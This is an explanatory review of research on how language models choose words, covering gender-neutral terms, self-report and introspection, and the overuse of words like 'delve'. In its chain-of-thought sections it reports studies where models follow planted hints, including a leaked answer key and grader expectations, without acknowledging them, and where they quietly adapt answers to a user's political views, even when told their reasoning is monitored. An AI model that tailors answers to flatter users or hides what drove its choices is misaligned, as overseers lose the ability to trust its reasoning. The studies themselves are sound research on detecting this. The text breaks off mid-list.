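Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, tested nine models, three each from the GPT-3, Flan-T5 and Llama families. They compiled 52 sets of role nouns, such as "chairperson, chairwoman, chairman", and put each word into sentences of the form "Casey is a ___", using 40 first names, half of them typical of neither gender. The neutral word's share is its probability divided by the total probability of all the words in its set, like the earlier measure of preference for "bread and butter". The calculation ignores every other word, including "chair", which many organisations use as the neutral title.

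The words in some sets also differ in more than gender. A cow herder is not quite a cowboy, and "maniac" does not mean the same as "madman", so a low share can have causes unrelated to gender. This matters less when measuring how the share changes between prompts that use the same sets.

The researchers also compared "they" with "he" and "she" in 40 sentences, such as "Hayden left ___ computer on".

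### When the prompt mentions language

In one experiment, Watson and colleagues preceded the sentence with a list of the three words to choose from, a note that the person uses gender-neutral language, or a request for gender-inclusive language. A regression estimated how much each of these statements changed the share. The table converts some of these estimates into percentages for the plain sentence, assuming the regression used the standard log-odds scale.

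| Model | No statement | Three words listed | Person uses neutral language | Inclusive language requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-curie-001) | 31% | 34% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 30% | 70% | 69% | 80% |
| Flan-T5 large | 22% | 47% | 27% | 24% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 23% | 32% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28% | 45% | 39% | 42% |

Overall frequency cannot explain these changes, because the candidate words stayed the same. The statements about neutral and inclusive language are a reason to change the wording, so a higher share of neutral words with those statements shows that the model followed the prompt, not that it was inconsistent.

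Listing the three words expresses no preference, yet it raised the neutral share in all nine models. Repeating one of the listed words at random would produce the neutral one a third of the time, which could account for Llama 2's 32% but not text-davinci-003's 70%. The list may have led text-davinci-003 to compare the alternatives. Contextual probability explains the result at least as well, because a text that mentions "chairman", "chairwoman" and "chairperson" together is probably discussing inclusive language and may well recommend the neutral word.

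The GPT and Llama models also gave the neutral word a larger share when prompted for the "best" word instead of the "most likely" one. Watson and colleagues count this as inconsistency, but a person could consistently predict that most people would write "chairman" and still recommend "chairperson".

The gap between principle and usage is clearer for pronouns. By the same conversion, Llama 3.1 gave "they" a share of 4% with no statement and 80% when the prompt stated that the person uses they/them pronouns. A general request for gender-inclusive language raised the share only to 7%. "She" or "he" might seem inclusive enough for names typical of women or men, but half of the names were not typical of either. The model could evidently use "they" when the prompt included the person's pronouns, but it rarely applied the general principle. In text-davinci-003, the same general request raised the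 share from 5% to 75%.

### "Correct" and "natural" language

In the other experiment, Watson and colleagues asked models for language with one of seven good qualities, such as "correct" or "natural", and compared the results with those of prompts to sound progressive or conservative. For role nouns, "correct" language was closer to the progressive wording in some models and to the conservative wording in others. For pronouns, the models' "correct" language was closer to the conservative wording.

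Watson and colleagues then replaced the political labels with attitudes, such as wanting to be inclusive or to follow traditional values. The results for the "correct" and "natural" prompts were now closer to the conservative side in almost every case. The researchers interpret this as a political bias in what the models treat as good language. But the comparison only shows which side is nearer. Requests for inclusive language greatly raised the share of neutral words, so even a prompt with no effect could end up nearer to the conservative side.

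Despite the paper's title, neither experiment involved asking the models for their reasons. Both recorded which words the models favoured when a prompt drew attention to language, and used those choices as a proxy for stated principles.

Contextual probability fits the results best. As Watson and colleagues note, people are more likely to use neutral terms when they are thinking about language. A model trained on their writing would learn the same pattern. Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, since text-davinci-003 was the only one of the nine models that had it. Preference training and other kinds of later training may still have affected the size of the response. The experiments did not test whether a model adapts to its reader, because the prompts stated the aim outright and never changed who would read the sentence.

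### Later models and a look inside

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that companies often withhold token probabilities, and OpenAI removed access to them even for the GPT models in this study.

Studies of written output suggest that usage still varies. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) covered models including GPT-4o and Claude 4. Some models used "they" as a neutral fallback, but less often than the researchers expected, and Claude 4 often changed a pronoun to match the gender it associated with the person. *ProText* (2026) gives examples of GPT and Gemini models keeping a text neutral. In one, a GPT model summarizing someone's text about their partner Parker called the writer "an individual". These examples don't show how often the models do this.

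A similar gap between claims and usage appears with varieties of English. According to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026), models that claim to write in a non-standard variety still favor standard English.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identifies neurons, individual units of the network, that respond selectively to feminine, masculine or neutral sentences in two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The models were then asked to rewrite sentences in one of these forms with the neurons for the other two switched off. The paper reports that this controlled the wording more precisely than two earlier methods.

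In the larger of the two datasets, most of these neurons were in the first one to three layers. Early layers mainly process the words a model has just read, so many of the neurons may only register that "chairman" is masculine. The prompts also specified which form to use, so the intervention helps explain how a model carries out a request for neutral wording, but not why it would choose "chairperson" without one.

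### Reasons given after the choice

When a user asks a model why it wrote "chairperson", the model reads the conversation so far, including that word, and continues it. Another model could read the same conversation and write an equally plausible reason. The first model's reason is evidence about its original choice only if the reason depends on something inside that model that an outsider can't see.

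Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. It also describes an apparent case of introspection that lacks privileged access. Models can report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. But after a prompt to write a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. Another model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as accurately.

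Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied this test to grammar and word choice. They used 21 open models from 2024, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and measured each preference in two ways. The direct preference for one word over another comes from their probabilities:

direct = log P(word 1 | context) − log P(word 2 | context)

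To measure the model's stated preference, the researchers asked it a question such as which of two words better continues a text, to be answered with "1" or "2". They asked it with the words in both orders and averaged the results, so that a tendency to answer "1" would cancel out.

Suppose that after "they lost the path in the", a model gives "woods" a probability of 0.3 and "forest" 0.2. Its direct preference for "woods" is log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. When asked about the two words, it gives "woods" 60% when "woods" is option 1 but only 30% when it is option 2. The log ratios are log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, which average −0.22. This model is more likely to write "woods" but states a preference for "forest".

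Both methods were fairly accurate on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but their answers agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right on 85% of pairs, for example, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance and on only about 81% with a kappa of 0.25.

Weak agreement could still reflect some self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues also compared each model's stated preferences with other models' direct preferences. Some of these models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If a model has privileged access to its own preferences, the preferences it states should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage, and the correlations were small even within a single model, never above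 0.25. For the grammar comparison, they used 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed at least a little, since pairs that every model gets right can't be used to detect self-knowledge.

They repeated the test on word prediction, with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. Again, the models showed no special access to their own probabilities. The task resembles asking a model whether it would write "forest" or "woods", so the result suggests that a model's answer is a poor substitute for measuring what it writes.

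The models were asked which word or sentence was better, not which one they would produce, so some mismatch between their answers and their probabilities is reasonable. Models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate on grammar when asked than when judged by their probabilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. But their results give no reason to treat a model's opinion about a word as a report of how it chose the word.

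### Reasons written before the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so unlike a later explanation, it can influence the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. A chain of thought is faithful if the relevant information passes from the prompt through the chain to the answer. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the chain is unfaithful and may only appear to have produced the answer.

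Suppose a prompt says that a letter is for a women's organisation, and the model writes in its chain of thought that a neutral title would be considerate, then uses "chairperson". If it would still have written "chairperson" after a chain of thought about something else, the stated reason did not determine the word. To find out, researchers would have to change or remove the chain of thought, as Kou and colleagues did when they cut chains short in their study of "some".

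A more common test plants a cue whose effect is known. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong answer. Young counted the hint as having influenced a model if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. Young then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and, for comparison, a combination of keyword rules and a panel of three other models.

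| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

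The large gap for the professor probably comes from different standards. The keyword rules accepted any phrase like "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the chain relied on the hint. A chain can mention the professor and then present the answer as independent reasoning.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and he attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement. Because the rate depends so much on the method, no single percentage describes how faithful chains of thought are.

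A keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Short answers may have no room for such details, but this means that the reasons in a final answer can leave out a cue that the chain mentions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that searching for particular words can be misleading.

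### When a model adapts to its reader

The hints in these tests point to an answer, whereas pragmatic reasoning depends on the reader. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about the user's views. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the user's profile or messages suggest a liberal or conservative outlook. Some prompts summarised the preference, while others included only raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, an outside program that the model can call.

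Gema and colleagues counted how often an answer took the user's side and how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to adapt to the user. The rate of unrecorded adaptation is

unrecorded = share taking the user's side × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers take the user's side and 60% of those have a recorded decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when the prompt stated it. They also recorded it less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, with a gap that ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably narrow this gap.

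These chains were least informative when the model had to infer what the reader would like, as a writer usually does. The reader may therefore have affected a model's choice of "chairperson" even if its chain never mentions the reader. However, some answers may have matched the user's view by coincidence. Across all models, answers took the user's side 43% to 58% of the time in each condition. Each question had two sides, so a model that always took the same side, regardless of the user, would match the user's about half the time. Gema and colleagues made such coincidences less likely by excluding questions on which the model already took a firm position without information about the user, but they could not rule out coincidence for every answer.

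### Training models to report on themselves

Training may improve models' reports about themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. Song and colleagues recount that the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models that had learned the same facts about that behaviour. They had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them, and explaining a choice requires that kind of self-knowledge. They also did badly when the answer was long, possibly because they predicted it by working it out internally.

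A model can sometimes predict its own output accurately using only a learned association. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with particular first or second words, chosen at random from a list of 50. The model could then answer questions like "What will my first word likely be?" without being trained on them. The researchers suggest that training had linked the words to the prompts and that the model used the same links when asked about itself. A model could similarly predict that it will write "chairperson" without any record of why.

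*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, on the introspection tasks it examined, a simple linear formula applied to a numerical representation of the input performed as well as the models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Showing that a report and a choice share a cause

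A report can accurately describe a behaviour without having the same cause as that behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore separates faithfulness, which here means that a report matches the behaviour, from grounding, which means that it arises from the process behind the behaviour. The paper counts a report as introspection only if it has both.

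They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights, between −100 and 100, for five features of a product. To score an option, the researchers expressed each feature as a fraction of its possible range, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results. Suppose, ignoring the other three features, that a character gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 50. A washing machine at 0.2 of the noise range and 0.4 of the capacity range scores −20 + 20, or 0. One at 0.6 and 0.8 scores −60 + 40, or −20, so the character prefers the first.

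The training data showed the model which option was right but not the weights. The researchers then asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it had weighted each feature. Because the weights were random, it couldn't guess them from common sense, and because the conversations were separate, it couldn't work them out from its earlier answers.

For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, they compared two points in training.

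| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's choices and the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the model's reports and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The earlier version already chose well, but only the later version could describe how it chose, although it had received no training in reporting. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reports were more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers, possibly because information about preferences must be available early enough for the parts of the network that put it into words.

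To test for grounding, they trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on new characters. They built one adapter in each pair on the earlier version and the other on the later version, and kept 32 pairs in which both made good choices but only one gave accurate reports. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 for the adapters that gave accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

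These scores only estimate cause and effect, so the researchers checked them directly by switching on just the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring the effect on the other. To recover the same fraction of an adapter's effect, the accurate reporters needed between an eighth and a twelfth as many parts. This shows that the reports and the choices partly depended on the same weights, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation.

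The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't confidently identify a grounded report from a single model. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right for unrelated reasons. The preferences they studied were also much simpler than the reasons for choosing a word. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) instead trains models to report simple internal signals, in a task where researchers can check whether the report depends on the signal.

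To apply the same standard to "chairperson", researchers would first establish from the model's usage what affects its choice, for example by changing the reader and measuring the word's probability. They would then ask the model for its reason in a separate conversation and check that it matched what they had found. Finally, they would change the parts of the network that produce the choice and see whether the stated reason changed too. No study has yet done all this for near-synonyms.

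### People misreport their reasons too

One could object that this standard is unfair, since people also give wrong reasons for what they do. Song and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 psychology paper on the limits of self-report. Watson and colleagues note that people's use of gender-neutral words often differs from their stated principles about those words. For example, someone may sincerely recommend "chairperson" and still say "chairman" out of habit.

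This weakens one argument against language models. If people can choose words for a listener and then explain the choice wrongly, a model's wrong explanation doesn't show that it chose without considering the reader. The gap Watson and colleagues found between usage and principle fits both accounts of word choice equally well.

However, the objection does not make a model's explanation any more trustworthy. Researchers can test whether people consider their listeners by changing the listener, as in the New York postcard study, instead of relying on people's own explanations. They can test a model the same way.

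## "Delve": words that models use more often than people do

In 2020, the word "delves" occurred about once in every five million words of biomedical research abstracts. ChatGPT used it about once in every 5,500 words when writing the same kind of abstract. This is a problem for both explanations of word choice. A model that reproduced the frequencies of human text would almost never write "delves". A writer thinking of the reader would also have little reason to use it, since "This study delves into the effects of" is no more informative than "This study examines the effects of".

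### Finding the words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified such words using 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research. They compared how often each word occurred in 2020 and in the first months of 2024, and found that about 7,300 words had become significantly more common. Starting with the largest increases, they discarded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 with no obvious explanation.

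To find which words ChatGPT overuses, they next had its GPT-3.5 version summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. The new abstracts covered the same research as the originals, so differences in topic could not explain differences in wording. From the list of 50, they kept the words that were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the human ones. This removed "mash", although it had become ten times as common in PubMed. The final list had 21 entries, with "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" counted separately.

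The table shows occurrences per million words for some of them. Juzek and Ward also tested GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4o-mini | Preprint abstracts | Mostly news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183.2 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163.0 | 316.1 | 17.9 | 4.8 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
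| realm | 2.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 54.5 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| surpasses | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| boasts | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.1 |

ChatGPT probably does not account for all of the increase in these words in PubMed. If it had written every 2024 abstract in the style of this experiment, "realm" would have reached 10.7 per million, slightly below its actual rate. According to an analysis of excess vocabulary described in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were processed with a language model. Scientists may have used other models or prompts, or adopted the words in their own writing, and some of the words were already becoming more common.

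Models also overuse words in other kinds of writing. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models, and "muttered" for 82.1%.

### The causes they tested

ChatGPT could simply have repeated its training text, if these words were more common there than in PubMed. Juzek and Ward looked at preprints, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news, and concluded that ChatGPT used the words far more often. This is true of "delves" and "intricate", but "boasts" is more common in news than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "surpasses" is more common in preprints. ChatGPT may have learned to use those two words at the rate they appear in another kind of text.

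Some commentators had suggested that "delve" is common in the English of the people who rate responses, for example in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of English from different countries. But the collection has only about a million words from most countries, too few to measure the frequency of a word that might occur once or twice in a million.

To test architecture and algorithms as possible causes, the researchers compared two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The base version was only pretrained, while the chat version was also trained on example dialogues and human ratings. They measured per-word entropy, which they interpret as how surprising a text is to the model. The base version scored 1.616 on human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's. The chat version scored 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's text was more predictable to it. Both versions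 have the same architecture, which suggests that the later training caused the difference. However, the score covers the whole abstract, so the difference may have little to do with the 21 words. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the dialogues from that of the ratings.

Finally, they asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. They kept 607 ratings after excluding careless answers. The raters had no significant preference overall. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. By 2024, "delve" was widely known as a sign of AI writing, so these raters may have disliked a word that earlier raters had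 liked. The prompts had also required particular words, such as "surpasses", even in abstracts where they didn't fit.

Juzek and Ward therefore left the cause open. They considered human feedback a plausible cause, particularly if hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality. Later papers don't always report this uncertainty. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says they concluded that preference training is the most likely origin, while *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), about models' overuse of a rhetorical figure, correctly describes the question as unresolved.

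### Before and after human feedback

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, returned to the question using two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had them continue the text. The base version had only been pretrained. The Instruct version had also been trained on human preferences, and to follow instructions, use tools and avoid harm.

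"Underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the base version's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct version's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences in the text, so the exact size of that increase is unreliable, but the direction is clear. The procedure also picked up some words by accident, such as "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version kept to the subject.

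The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and it used 813 of these more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of the abstracts. So almost all the words that became more common during later training are ones the finished model overuses by human standards.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. They scored each word by its percentage increase between the two versions, divided by 1,000, so one use of "underscore" adds about 2.8 to an abstract's score. The Instruct version wrote 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts. They removed variants that contained any of the 21 words from the first study, then chose 30 pairs of similar length with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

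They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. In the 4,039 ratings that passed their checks, people chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time. The difference from 50% was highly significant in a chi-square test, but this test treats the ratings as independent, and each person rated up to 20 pairs. The researchers also fitted a regression that allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but the significant result they report from it compares 52.4% with 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%, which is consistent with no preference.

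People preferred the high-scoring abstracts 54.5% of the time when they didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when they did, perhaps because people had come to recognise that word too. The comparison of the two Llama versions is good evidence that later training causes the overuse. There is much weaker evidence that raters' taste for particular words is responsible.

### Common words in reward models

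Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between responses and use its scores in place of human ratings. The scores should reflect quality, regardless of how common the words are. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, checked this in ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary, at least 128,000 in all, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

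The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to words that are more common in English. Positive words tend to be common, which could produce the effect by itself, so the last column controls for how positive or negative each word is.

| Question | Models favouring common words | After allowing for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
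| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to explain much of the effect for "best" and some of it for "greatest", but none of it for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference for common words comes from pretraining, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. They compare it to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they encounter often.

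This tendency holds only on average. The highest-ranked words for one of the ten models included "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. One-word answers also differ greatly from ordinary prose, so the results don't show that a reward model would favour the more common of "forest" and "woods" in a description.

### How preference training could do both

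A preference for common words appears to conflict with the overuse of "delve", but the same training could produce both. As in the earlier discussion of preference training and the RSA rule, ideal training multiplies each response's pretrained probability by an exponential of its reward. For two responses to the same prompt, this gives

new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and β sets the penalty for straying from the pretrained probabilities. Reward models usually turn preferences into rewards so that the difference r₁ − r₂ is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first response. If raters prefer it 52.4% of the time, the difference is log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

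Suppose β is 0.04, and a pretrained model would open an abstract with "delves into" 1% of the time and "examines" 99% of the time. If raters preferred the version with "delves" by the same small margin, ideal training would multiply its odds by about 11, raising its probability from 1% to 10%. Real training falls short of this ideal, and the 52.4% came from abstracts that differed in many words. Still, a preference too slight for any rater to notice could make a rare word conspicuous.

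The reward depends on the prompt and the whole response, so its effect on word choice can vary with context. At the start of an abstract, "delves" may increase the reward because it sounds scholarly. Elsewhere, raters may have no opinion about a word, and the reward model's bias towards common words could then make the usual choice even more frequent. No study here tested both effects in one model, so this remains a possible explanation.

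A word can also spread without anyone preferring it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. It attributes the habit to small training incentives meant to encourage a playful style. By its account, some of the rewarded responses happened to mention these creatures, so the model produced more such responses, and some of those became examples for further training.

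### Text that is harder to read

Models also overuse unusual combinations of words. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty.

| Feature | Example from a model |
|---|---|
| Verb made from a noun | "So yes - calendar it." |
| Thing as the subject of a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." |
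| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |

They also measured how far apart grammatically related words are, how many word pairs in the text never occur in a reference corpus, and how improbable the text's three-word sequences are.

The nine main models included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each held ten casual conversations with another model that played the user, fixed bugs in five software projects while discussing the work, and wrote 70 persuasive essays on topics set for American school students. Five small Llama and Olmo models also wrote essays, and three of them held conversations.

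A rare phrase may be the only good way to say something. To find out whether easier wording was available, Clark and colleagues translated every sentence into Japanese and back with a translation program. These paraphrases should keep the meaning but change the wording. If a feature is less common in them, the model used it where an alternative was available.

In nearly all cases, the nine models' text had more unattested word pairs and less probable word sequences than paraphrases of it. Verbs made from nouns, inanimate things described as acting like living beings, and clauses without "that" were also mostly more common in the models' text. The effects were smaller in the essays. Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of this difference would occur with any text. But the Llama models and the base version of Olmo showed little or no effect on the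 word-sequence measures. Within the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base version to the chat version to the reasoning version, which again suggests that later training contributes to them.

All nine models used more rare word sequences than the student essays did, and more things as subjects of verbs like "eat". The researchers kept only high-scoring essays, but the students were in grades 6 to 12, and adult writers might also use rarer phrases than these students do. The translation test is stronger evidence because it compares each model's text with another version of the same text.

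These results count against the crudest form of retrieval, because a program that repeated the most familiar phrases would produce fewer unattested word pairs than people do. The results also weaken the claim that models choose words with their readers in mind, since easier wording was usually available. But Clark and colleagues measured features of the text and did not test readers. A familiar object relative like "the job you hate" is easy to understand, and a programmer may prefer a dense summary to a longer one. Models often use wording that should be harder to read than the alternatives, but how much this affects a particular reader is unknown.

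### Training to save tokens

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming is responsible, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow the text. If long texts are also costly, models may learn to compress. To test this, they trained a small Qwen2.5 model to turn lists of facts into sentences, with the reward

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

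"Knew that the answer was wrong" and "knew the answer was wrong" are equally correct, but the second is one token shorter, so it loses less reward to the length penalty. If training reaches its optimum, the penalty multiplies the odds of the shorter version by exp(λ/β). With β at 0.04, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3 when λ is 0.01, but by a factor of 12 when λ is 0.1.

In the experiment, the model left out "that" more often as the length penalty increased. When the researchers removed the penalty for straying from the original model, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop "that" in over 98% of the cases it was trained on. People vary more and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The model also began to drop "that" more often in phrases it wasn't trained on, such as "sure (that)". Of four less similar wording choices, only one shifted, from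 "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof".

This demonstrates a possible cause in one small model. It doesn't show that the developers of frontier models used such a penalty, and dropping "that" is very different from writing "delve". Human feedback tends to reward longer responses, so the pressure to compress and the overuse of scholarly words may come from different parts of training.

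In the reference games described earlier, GPT-5 gave its partner far more detail than necessary. Using too many words and using too few could have the same cause if neither kind of training rewards text that is easy to understand. Vaduguru and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded short descriptions only if the listener found the right picture. Developers may already be correcting the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

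### People who pick up the models' words

All of these comparisons need a sample of human language, but models have begun to change how people write and speak. In written text, it is hard to tell whether a person chose "delve" or pasted it from a chatbot. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying speech. The latest version of the paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes, selected with a program that detects spontaneous conversation.

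"Delve" might have become more common even without ChatGPT. To estimate how common, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If "delve" then appears in 2.0% of episodes in some month and the synthetic control in 1.4%, "delve" is 43% above its expected level.

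| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after the release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The increase in science and technology is the best established, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The increase in education was not quite statistically significant. The later decline began around mid-2024, when "delve" had become notorious and OpenAI had made GPT-4o available for free. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 increased in use, 13 of them clearly.

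Podcasts cannot show how any one speaker acquired a word, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a reference game in which a chatbot described the target picture. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", assigned at random. Participants also described the target aloud, and they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other synonym 17%.

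After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, against 23% for its synonym. When they had to choose between the two words for an object, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. Random assignment makes the experiment strong evidence that the chatbot caused the change. It covered only one session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

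This changes what a measure of overuse means. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) defines overuse as

log (share of model texts containing the word / share of human texts containing it)

and any change in human usage changes the lower part of the fraction. ChatGPT's rate for "delves" in the experiment by Juzek and Ward was about 870 times the PubMed rate in 2020 but only 13 times the rate in 2024. The model's behaviour is identical in both comparisons. Podcasts from the last six months of the data would distort the result in the opposite direction, because speakers now avoid "delve". The direction can also depend on the language. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* recounts a comparison in which AI-associated words became rarer relative to baseline words in six languages, including Korean.

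"Delve" appears far more often in recent web text than in the text earlier models trained on. If a new model uses the word as often as its training data does, it is following contextual probability, even though the word may have become common through an earlier model's preference training. Models trained on text shaped by other models may also write with less variety. Human language in the training data was thought to limit this loss, but Yakura and colleagues conclude that it is no longer independent of the models, because people now pick up words from them.

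Researchers can still measure overuse by comparing model output with text from before November 2022, as Juzek and Ward did with abstracts from 2020. But almost all of their 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so an older baseline will make more of this ordinary change look like overuse by models.

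## What outputs alone can show about internal reasoning

Many of the experiments above rely on the same short argument:

1. A system that weighs the purpose of its words would change them when the purpose changes.
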